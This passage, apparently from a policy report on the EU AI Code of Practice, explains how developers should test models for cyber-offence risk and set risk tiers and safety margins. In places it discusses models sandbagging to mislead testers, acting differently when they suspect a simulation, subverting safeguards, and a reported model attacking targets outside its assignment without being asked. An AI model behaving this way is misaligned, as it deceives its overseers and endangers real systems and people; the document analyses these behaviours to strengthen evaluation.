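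Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks can test only for what its designers thought to look for. For cyber offence, a signatory could let experienced hackers use the model freely for a few weeks and see what they achieve. They might find that it is mediocre at breaking into servers but very good at reading a stolen network diagram. Such a finding is hard to reproduce, so the signatory would then need to test that ability under controlled conditions.

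### Testing with an attacker's resources

A weak test set-up can make a capable model look harmless. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, the technical work that brings out a model's full capability. Testers can give the model more computing time, better tools or better instructions, or train it further on the kind of task being tested. They can also improve its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run commands, keep notes and divide a long job into parts.

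At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the signatory's scenarios and test the model the way people are likely to use it. If customers already run similar models as coding agents with a command line, the signatory must test its own model with comparable tools, unless it can exclude such use.

The ransomware group in the hospital scenario can write its own scaffolding and pay for many attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will probably fail if testers try once, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A signatory that gives its model a single attempt with a short time limit is therefore likely to underestimate the model's ability.

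Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (performing worse than it could). They can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, or train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. Neither check is conclusive, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the training may teach it a skill it lacked.

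Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. If a model declines to write an exploit, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Under Appendix 3.4, testers must have adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that follows instructions without refusing, if the company has one. They also need enough engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that lower a score. Tests of this version don't show how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

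The same appendix requires a testing team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent research experience, having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. The team must have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

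Whether 20 days is enough for a cyber test depends largely on what the team has already built. A team with a working simulated network could connect a new model, fix the first failures and repeat the runs in that time, but probably not if it had to build the network first. Since the period is only an example, a signatory could justify a shorter one for a simple benchmark and should allow more time for a new and complicated test.

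### Question sets

The Code accepts question sets as one method of evaluation. They are cheap to run and easy for another team to repeat. For cyber offence, they measure knowledge, such as whether a model can explain a type of software flaw or recognise an attack technique. Their external validity is poor, because knowing how a flaw works is only a small part of using it against a live server. A low score is also weak evidence of low capability, since an agent with web access can look up what it doesn't know.

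The benchmarks that developers most often report contain very few questions on hacking. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They found 31 questions on offensive cyber capability, 29 of them in MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Including questions on related traits, such as tool use, autonomy and lawlessness, raised their count for cyber offence to 1,595, or 0.8%. That count is generous, because 1,353 of the questions concern lawlessness and need not involve computers.

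The language model sorted the questions reasonably reliably, agreeing substantially with human experts on a sample of 597. Errors could still change a count as small as 31, but even 300 questions would be less than 0.2% of the total.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues picked general benchmarks that developers commonly report, plus a newer exam. None is specifically about hacking, and they left out coding tests, so their result provides little evidence of how well specialised cyber benchmarks cover the risk. Cybench has only 40 tasks but is far more informative about hacking than all of MMLU, so the number of questions is not a good guide to quality. The study does establish that a signatory cannot rely on its scores in the usual general benchmarks as evidence about cyber offence. Prandi and colleagues recommend a broader range of evidence that includes adversarial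 testing and monitoring.

Other question sets measure whether a model is willing to help. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website that grades 18 models on the four risks in the Code. The cyber grade combines three benchmarks. AgentHarm checks whether a model accepts cybercrime and fraud tasks, but gives it no tools to carry them out. CySecBench rates replies to requests for attack code, from a flat refusal to a complete working answer. The third, from the CyberSecEval collection, checks whether replies to requests about known attack techniques would really help.

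A higher score on the dashboard means that a model is safer. In the worst-case view, Anthropic's models score 73.3 out of 100 for cyber offence and Mistral's score 10.2. Mistral's models score lower because they comply more often, which does not show that they are better at hacking. Only CySecBench and CyberSecEval take much account of the quality of the help. A model that refused every request would get full marks, even if it could take over a network once somebody had removed its safeguards. Emmerson and colleagues recognise this and separately show how often models refuse legitimate security questions.

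Visitors to the dashboard can also include capability in the grade. The formula is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's capability and w is the weight the visitor gives to capability. With s at 80, c at 50 and w at 0.5, the adjusted score is about 63. However, c comes from an index of general intelligence, so the adjusted score still does not measure hacking skill.

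The project does provide evidence on internal validity. Emmerson and colleagues reworded each request and placed it in invented workplace situations. Overall scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only a model's worst response to each request instead of the average. A signatory that tests each request with a single wording could therefore badly misjudge how its model behaves.

### Hacking exercises and real software flaws

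In a capture-the-flag exercise, like those in Cybench, the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". These exercises measure practical skill at individual tasks, such as exploiting a badly written website or breaking weak encryption. Scoring is automatic and leaves little room for bias because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Anyone with the same files and software can repeat the test.

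These exercises have two main weaknesses. People publish solutions to old competition tasks, so a model may have seen them in training. The tasks also differ from real intrusions, because each has a small target and a solution that the player knows exists. A high score is a good reason to run harder tests. If a model scores low after proper elicitation, that is some evidence that it is weak at the technical steps, but little evidence about its ability to phish or plan a long operation.

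The small number of tasks also limits precision. The "state of the art" model in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues could solve 55% of Cybench, or 22 of its 40 tasks. If those 40 tasks were a random sample of similar exercises, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on such exercises would run from roughly 40% to 70%. A rise from 55% to 60% in the next model would mean two more solved tasks, which could easily be chance.

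In vulnerability discovery tests, testers ask the model to find a flaw in real software and, ideally, to prove that an attacker could use it. This task corresponds directly to one of the examples in Appendix 1.4. The tests have better external validity than competition exercises because the code is as large and untidy as the code that hospitals run.

Internal validity is harder to establish. When a model finds nothing in a program, the tester cannot tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none it could reach. Testers can avoid this by using programs with known flaws, as BountyBench does, but the model may have read about them in training. One remedy is to use flaws made public after the model's training ended, though the signatory then has to update the test with newer flaws for each new model.

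Testing a model on previously unknown flaws prevents it from recalling them from its training data, but makes the test harder to reproduce. The testers have to tell the software's maker and wait for a repair before they can responsibly let others repeat the test. They also need to report how often the model found a flaw separately from how often it turned one into a working attack, because the hospital's attackers need a working attack, or at least enough of one to complete the rest themselves.

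### Simulated networks

None of these tests shows whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Testers measure that on a cyber range, a simulated network that people or models can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range that imitates a corporate network. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

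In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model had completed it in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

A range tests planning, persistence and recovery from mistakes as well as technical skill, and comes closest to what Appendix 1.4 calls "operational use". Success also depends heavily on reliability. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with about a 96.3% chance of success at each step would complete the whole attack 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance would complete it 60% of the time. A small improvement in reliability could therefore double the number of complete attacks, and a model that never finishes may be only slightly behind one that does. A signatory should thus report how far each run got as well as the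 number of complete runs.

AISI's range had no active defenders, so even conspicuous activity by a model drew no response. In a real company, security staff may notice strange logins, disconnect a machine or reset passwords, and detection software may block a tool that worked in the simulation. It would be wrong to use 30% or 60% in the hospital risk model as the chance of a successful attack, because the results fit a poorly monitored network better than one with a competent security team.

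The range may also understate the danger. The models worked alone, while a ransomware group can help a model that gets stuck and may not need to complete every step before demanding a ransom. The 20-hour estimate gives a sense of scale, but a comparison with experts who had attempted the same range would be stronger evidence.

### What ten runs can prove

A model that succeeds in three of ten runs has an observed success rate of 30%, but a model with a different true rate could easily produce the same result. The usual exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%. These intervals assume that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions.

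The intervals overlap a great deal. If the newer checkpoint were no better than the older one, and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as three and six would still occur about 37% of the time. The results are compatible with a large improvement, and other evidence may support one, but these 20 runs don't establish it. Equal scores of three in ten also don't show that GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview are equally capable.

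They do prove that these models can complete attacks on this network, though a single genuine success would have been enough to prove it. A signatory needs many more runs to show that a model almost never succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the signatory needs about 300 failures in a row, the point at which 0.99^n falls to 5%. The table gives the corresponding limits for other numbers of runs.

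| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate of one in four. Three hundred runs of a 20-hour task are expensive, but a company can do many at once, and Appendix 3.4 requires a computing budget that allows for parallel runs and repeats. AISI advises evaluators to include uncertainty estimates, which it considers critical for statistical validity.

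Three hundred failed runs on one network could all come from the same obstacle, such as an unusual login page, that another network might not have. The 1% limit would therefore hold only for that network and set-up, and more runs there would not change this. A signatory that has to choose between more runs and more networks should probably use part of its budget to test several different networks, with fewer runs and a wider interval for each.

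### Attacks that nobody requested

In all the capability tests described so far, someone tells the model to attack. Checking whether a model would attack on its own initiative requires a different test, in which the model has an ordinary task or a limited assignment but could also carry out an attack outside it.

In September 2026 AISI published test results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The Next Web reported that month that a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All runs were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests and replies, were off.

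This is evidence of propensity, in particular what the Code calls "lawlessness". The test also indicates capability, at least against simulated targets, because the model had to complete the attack.

The rates do not apply directly to ordinary use, because such a test is designed to give the model an opportunity to attack, and most users will never give it one. The model may also have recognised that the targets were not real, which could make the result less worrying. But a model is harder to assess if it behaves differently when it suspects a simulation. With the classifiers off, the test measures the model itself, not the product that customers get.

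A signatory can collect some of this evidence with little extra work, because every run on a cyber range produces a log that testers can check for actions outside the assignment. Measure 3.2 also supports checking for such actions, since it requires open-ended testing explicitly aimed at finding unexpected behaviours.

### Human uplift studies

A human uplift study is the only common test that directly measures how much a model helps attackers. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, one with the model and one without, and give both the same attack to carry out in a safe environment. The uplift is the difference between the groups in success, speed or progress.

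The comparison group should have whatever help the baseline includes, or the study would overstate the uplift. The participants should also match the scenario. Computer science students may be a fair substitute for a talented beginner, but their results are weak evidence of what ten professional criminals could do with the model. Both groups need enough time, because volunteers who stop after an afternoon may never reach the stage where the model would have helped most.

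Such studies need many participants. Suppose 20% of people complete an attack without the model and 35% with it, a serious increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 138 people in each group, or 276 in total. A smaller study may find "no significant uplift" even if the model helps this much.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure cyber uplift well enough to meet the standard of Appendix 3. An adequate study would test a current model with few safeguards, use skilled elicitation, include a realistic comparison group, and report results separately for beginners and experts. Murray and colleagues estimated uplift rather than measuring it, so their figures do not meet the standard either. Such a study is difficult partly because recruiting and testing several hundred people takes months, and by the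 end the model may no longer be among the most advanced.

Tests of a model working alone can partly replace an uplift study, but only when the model succeeds. If a model can take over a network by itself, a beginner who can start it gains an ability that would otherwise take years to learn. The uplift is then obviously large, at least against similar networks, and doesn't need to be shown in a trial with volunteers. A model that fails alone might still greatly help a person who can correct its mistakes. A signatory whose model does poorly on a cyber range therefore needs an uplift study more than one whose model has already completed the attack.

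### Evaluators from outside the company

A company that tests its own model decides how hard to try, when to stop and which failures to investigate. Appendix 3.5 therefore requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model as well. The requirement applies to each systemic risk, so an outside study of biological weapons does not satisfy it for cyber offence.

The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, suitable information security and, if they need access to confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The signatory must give them the same kinds of resources its own team needs, including adequate time and access to model versions with few safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their express permission. A signatory that kept the evaluators' private cyber exercises could later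 train a model on them, even by accident.

One of the two exceptions to the duty applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to cyber offence. The new model must have no materially different scenario, and must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, state-of-the-art light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

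The reference model will normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model already on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify. In both cases the signatory must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risk unacceptable. A new frontier model will rarely benefit from this exception, because it will usually outscore anything released before July 2025. The exception is more useful for smaller models and modest updates.

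Saturated benchmarks could create a loophole. If the reference model already solves every task in a benchmark, the new model cannot score higher, even if it is much better at hacking. A signatory that relied on such a result would meet the literal condition on scores, but it would struggle to call the benchmark state of the art. It should use a test on which the reference model still fails some of the time.

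The other exception covers a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying those it identifies. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory with no evaluators yet should therefore plan for about eight weeks, four to find them and at least four for their work. If the search fails, it may proceed without them, but it must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much to allow, so a company that wants to avoid outside scrutiny has some incentive to make an unattractive offer and then report that nobody suitable applied.

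Under the glossary's definition, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its associates, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting this definition. It is less clear whether an ordinary fee for a single evaluation creates financial dependence, but if it did, few private firms could do the work.

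The AI Office is developing a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants generally welcomed the proposal but also raised concerns, suggested clarifications to the scoring system, and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission's report on the workshop, published in October 2026, gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as evaluation methods develop.

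The system covers evaluators whom providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explicitly excluded the requirements for the scientific panel and for the independent experts whom the Commission may itself appoint to test a model. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information in August 2026, and these also cover external evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

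## Risk tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

After testing a model and estimating its risk, a signatory has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria and explains them in its Framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. The Code sets no numerical limit on attacks, deaths or financial losses. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

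### What counts as a risk tier

For cyber offence, the criteria must include risk tiers, levels that a provider uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

- The signatory defines the tiers by what a model can do. It may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
- It can measure whether a model has reached a tier.
- At least one tier lies beyond the model it is assessing.

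A signatory may replace risk tiers with other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not one of the four that the Code specifies. For discrimination, it might limit how often a model treats similar job applicants differently. For cyber offence, which is one of the four, it cannot rely solely on a limit on expected losses, but it can combine such a limit with a capability tier.

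A signatory can measure a model's capability before release, whereas a tier based on actual damage would take effect only after an attack. But capability alone doesn't determine how much harm follows. Two models with the same hacking skill pose very different risks if one runs on the company's monitored servers and anyone can download the other.

Reaching a tier therefore doesn't by itself make the risk unacceptable. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe in general terms the safeguards the signatory would need at each tier, so in practice a tier mostly determines which precautions apply.

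The signatory must also justify why using its tiers this way "ensures" that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If its rule is to add a misuse filter at Tier 2, for example, it would have to estimate how many of the hospital attackers the filter would stop and explain why the remaining harm is tolerable. It needs to judge the overall risk separately, because two risks that are acceptable on their own may be unacceptable together, as with a model that is fairly good at hacking and sometimes ignores instructions.

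### OpenAI's two scales

OpenAI describes its cyber levels in two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy for severe risks, has two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers. This second document is the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code, and also serves as its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

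A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. Tier 2 in the newer document uses much the same language but adds that the model gives small organisations substantial uplift.

The Critical and Tier 3 levels are defined almost identically. A model with suitable tools reaches them if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches them if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

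At the High tier, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, safeguards against the model's misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and stronger security for the model. At the Critical tier, it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Tier 1, the broadest, includes models that offer no more help than public resources, but also models that give "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods. One of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign affecting several organisations. A model that helps the ransomware group adapt published attack code and move through one hospital network after another might therefore still be in Tier 1, if it doesn't automate the attack or remove a bottleneck. OpenAI would need to explain why the lowest tier's precautions are enough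 for such a model.

These tiers rely on terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "many", which nobody can measure directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies. It decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a tier. It then considers further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outsiders, and makes a "holistic judgment". The public summary does not give these threshold scores, so an outside reader cannot check whether a result should have put a model in Tier 2.

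### The METR template and other developers

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes the commitments of a hypothetical AI developer, with gaps for a real one to fill in. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, based it mainly on the Code and put it in the public domain. It binds no company, and METR says it doesn't believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

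METR's cyber tiers are still useful because they set numerical thresholds. The August 2025 version has one tier, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In November, METR added a second tier at 40 hours. Both tiers assume that testers have brought out the model's full capability.

| Level | Capability | Main consequence |
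|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |
| METR: tier 1 | 50% success on eight-hour challenges | Identity checks for advanced cyber use, monitoring for crime |
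| METR: tier 2 | 50% success on 40-hour challenges | Advanced cyber use only for thoroughly vetted customers |

AISI's 20-hour simulated network falls between METR's two tiers. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, which suggests that the model had passed the eight-hour tier, though one undefended network cannot represent all eight-hour challenges.

METR's tiers are easier to measure than OpenAI's, but they are less closely tied to harm. An eight-hour puzzle might require a skill that criminals rarely use, while OpenAI's wording refers to critical systems and the scale of attacks. Both METR tiers concern attacks that a model carries out by itself. METR points out that developers may need other tiers for uplift, and a signatory will need them under the Code's definition of cyber offence.

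Other signatories set their thresholds differently in the policies they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds below that level. A model that reaches the critical level needs tighter security and a safety case before release. The early alert provides a safety margin, but the framework has no higher cyber level for models that become more capable after reaching the critical one.

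Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but not for cyber operations, which it listed as a capability to investigate. This falls short of Measure 4.1, which requires signatories to have cyber tiers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's law. That framework covers cyber offence and sorts capabilities into tiers. Like OpenAI, Anthropic then had one document for its own policy and another for its legal duties.

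xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 used a simpler criterion for malicious use: the deployed system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. Anyone with the queries can check this, but it measures how well the refusals work. A superb hacking model and a hopeless one could both pass. Under the Code, xAI could keep the criterion as an addition to its capability tiers but could not use it in their place. The companies may have revised these texts since 2025. Mistral has the same duty to set cyber tiers for any systemic-risk model.

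### When a model reaches the top tier

The requirement for an unreached tier is easy to meet while models are weak. It became a practical problem on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. Because Critical and Tier 3 have nearly the same definition, Astra also appears to have reached the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's public Framework, which leaves no unreached tier.

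Read literally, Measure 4.1 then requires a Tier 4. Measure 1.1 supports this reading. It requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached, and a company cannot make that estimate without a higher tier. METR likewise notes that a company needs a second tier if its models have already reached METR's example tier for chemical and biological weapons.

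Models that can break into many well-defended critical systems without help can still differ in ways that affect the risk. One may succeed in 10% of attempts and another in 90%, or one may need a month and €100,000 in computing costs while another needs an afternoon. These differences could justify a level above the top tier, although a provider could object that such a level would be artificial because the top tier already describes the worst case and any model in it should already have the strictest safeguards the company can devise.

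OpenAI's risk tiers do not distinguish between models that have reached Critical, the highest tier. In November 2026 the company released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, compared with 42.4% for Astra and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The rating rose between GPT-5.6 Cyber and Astra, but it could not rise again for GPT-6 Cyber because Astra was already rated Critical. These are scores on one benchmark, and the smaller increase from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber may matter little in practice, but OpenAI's tiers cannot show whether it does.

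OpenAI does not appear to have published a further cyber tier. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI called for an approach that extends beyond its current Preparedness Framework and promised to develop that framework further, but it did not propose a new tier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

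These announcements mainly concern how OpenAI monitors and contains its models, which is useful but doesn't replace a risk tier that has not yet been reached. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework, which may include a Tier 4 that the public summary leaves out. If the unredacted version has no such tier, OpenAI's Framework does not meet the third condition for Astra.

A useful Tier 4 would measure something that Tier 3 does not. It might require a model to complete a Tier 3 attack in nine of ten attempts against a network with an active security team, or to attack 100 such networks at once for less than €1,000 each. It could also include propensity, such as how often the model attacks systems outside its assignment. Tiers must be "appropriate", so they should not be too remote. A signatory could technically comply by defining a tier that no model will reach for decades, such as "can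 shut down every power grid in the world", but that would give it no reason to prepare before a model became much more dangerous.

### The safety margin

A signatory may not compare a test score with a tier and stop there. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin, an allowance for error in the assessment, for later change and for safeguards that fail. Samwald and colleagues name three things whose limitations, changes and uncertainties it must take into account:

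- the sources of the risk, which may grow after the assessment, for instance because the model's capabilities improve;
- the assessment itself, which may have failed to bring out the model's full capability, or may use a method that has been wrong before;
- the safeguards, which attackers may get round or switch off, or which the model itself may subvert.

The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, but a signatory could estimate it from its own past assessments. Suppose its tier begins at eight-hour tasks and a new model manages 5.5-hour tasks. The company retests some earlier models a year after their first assessment, using the newest tools and prompts and more computing time, and finds that they can now manage tasks 20–60% longer. With a 60% increase, the new model would manage 8.8-hour tasks, so the company should treat it as having reached the tier. This calculation covers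 the first two sources of uncertainty together, since a better result a year later may come from a new tool or from something the first testers missed.

Safeguards need a separate allowance. In the hospital example, without working safeguards, the model added €212 million to the expected yearly loss. If safeguards prevent 90% of that increase, about €21 million remains. If they prevent 60%, about €85 million remains. A company that would accept €50 million has to show that, after attackers have had months to work on its safeguards, they will still prevent closer to 90% of the increase than 60%.

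OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. It applied this rule to Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, which announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities. More than three weeks later, OpenAI concluded that the model had them.

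This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a poor or unfinished test leads to more caution. Its weakness is that "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. One assessor may rule out a level when there is a 10% chance that the model has reached it, and another only when the chance is 1%. A signatory must detail its margins in the Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. It should therefore state what chance of error it was willing to accept.

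A wide margin also has drawbacks. If a company treats every model as dangerous, security researchers lose access to tools that could help them protect hospitals, and staff may come to see the tiers as a formality. The Code's principle of proportionality allows a narrower margin when the evidence is good. A company that has tested a model on many networks, with skilled outside evaluators, can justify a narrower margin more easily than a company that has run a single benchmark.

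### Forecasting the next tier

Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may use surveys or forecasts that it produces with other providers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

AISI's measurements give a starting point. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. After t months, the length will have grown by a factor of

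2^(t / 4.7)

which is about 2.4 after six months and 5.9 after twelve. If a company's best model has just reached METR's eight-hour tier and its successors follow the trend, they will manage tasks of about 19 hours after six months and 47 hours after a year. They would pass the 40-hour tier after about 11 months.

The date depends on the doubling time. The models would pass the 40-hour tier after about nine months if the doubling time is four months, and after about 19 if it is eight, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single date. Individual releases can also fall far from the trend. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company responded by planning as though each new model could reach High, which is sensible when the next tier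 may be only one release away.

The growth factor of 5.9 applies to successive models, each with new training, so it should be used in this forecast and not in the safety margin. A model that the company leaves unchanged improves only through better tools, better prompts and more computing time. Multiplying its 5.5 hours by 5.9 would give 32 hours, and a margin that large would put almost every model above almost every tier. The margin should be based on evidence about unchanged models, such as the retests in the earlier example.

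Updates complicate this distinction. METR notes that the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as one model. A company may release a model in March, then train it further and release a version in September that is much better at hacking. Legally, both are versions of the same model. The safety margin set in March could not reasonably cover that much extra training, so the company should run new tests on the September version. The Code requires this anyway if the capabilities change materially.

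The forecast also shows whether the tiers are far enough apart. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must reassess its Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to believe the Framework has become inadequate. METR's two tiers differ by a factor of five, which is less than a year's growth at AISI's rate. A company could reach the first tier just after one annual review and pass the second tier before the next review, so it should either review more often or prepare the safeguards for both tiers at once. OpenAI's public summary contains no forecast for cyber offence, though the version for the AI Office must include one.

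### Proceeding or stopping

Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as release. A company cannot wait until launch to decide whether to proceed, because a model that breaks out of a test environment can cause damage before it is released.

The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. Suppose a model's risks are acceptable now, but the company plans to connect it to a tool that lets customers run 1,000 copies at once. If the company predicts from its risk modelling that an attacker could then reach many more hospitals, it must put safeguards in place before it adds the tool.

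In either case, the company must make the risks acceptable and keep them so. If necessary, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also add safeguards, then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. This cycle repeats until the company can justify proceeding or abandons the model.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For the purposes of the Code, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. By then, OpenAI had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Measure 4.2 calls for this kind of decision, which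 is expensive for a company with competitors.

OpenAI's commitment to halt development at Critical lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards and controls, and OpenAI itself decides when it has done so. Two days after placing Astra at Critical, the company released the model with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. The release can be consistent with both the company's policy and the Code if those protections are good enough. But reaching the top tier does not in itself prevent release, so the justification has to rest on the safeguards.

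### Who decides what is acceptable

Critics can object that the Code lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable, even though the provider has the most to gain from a lenient limit. If a model adds €212 million a year to the losses of European hospitals, patients and taxpayers bear the added losses while the provider collects the revenue. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to meet a limit on catastrophic failures set by the regulator.

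OpenAI's two frameworks show how much freedom a company has in setting harm thresholds. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The hypothetical €20 billion attack on shared hospital software would meet the Frontier Governance Framework's cost threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

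Even the lower limits could miss a large part of the risk because they apply to single incidents. The 48 ordinary hospital attacks in the example cost €4 million each, so a company that looked only for billion-dollar incidents would overlook all of them, even though the Code expressly mentions attack scaling. OpenAI presents its figures as examples of severe harm, so it could still count such a campaign, but it would have to say so in its risk model.

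Competition can also push developers to accept more risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Under the Code, a competitor's weaker safeguards are a poor reason to accept more risk, because each signatory must determine whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

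Defenders of the Code can answer that the tiers are subject to checks even though signatories set them. The signatory must justify its tiers in the Framework and explain in the Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail. It must also keep the Framework at least state of the art. If one company publishes cyber tiers with clear numbers, another with vague tiers will find it harder to claim that its own meet that standard. A company that changes a tier so that a new model doesn't reach it must record the change and its reasons in a changelog.

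Fixed limits in the Code would also have had problems. A limit based on the benchmarks of summer 2025 would have been out of date within a year. Published estimates of cyber losses are so uncertain that a legal maximum in euros would have encouraged companies to adjust their assumptions until their estimated losses fell within it.

This reply is convincing on measurement but much less so on the level of risk. "State of the art" describes how well a company assesses and reduces risk, and a company can use excellent methods to estimate the risk at €292 million a year and then accept it. If every developer tolerates the same high level, comparing them won't reveal the problem. The AI Office may also have only about a week to read the criteria before the model is on sale, because a provider need not confirm its first Framework until two weeks before placing the model on the market and then has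 five business days to give the AI Office access. Measure 4.2 does not make the release depend on the AI Office's approval.

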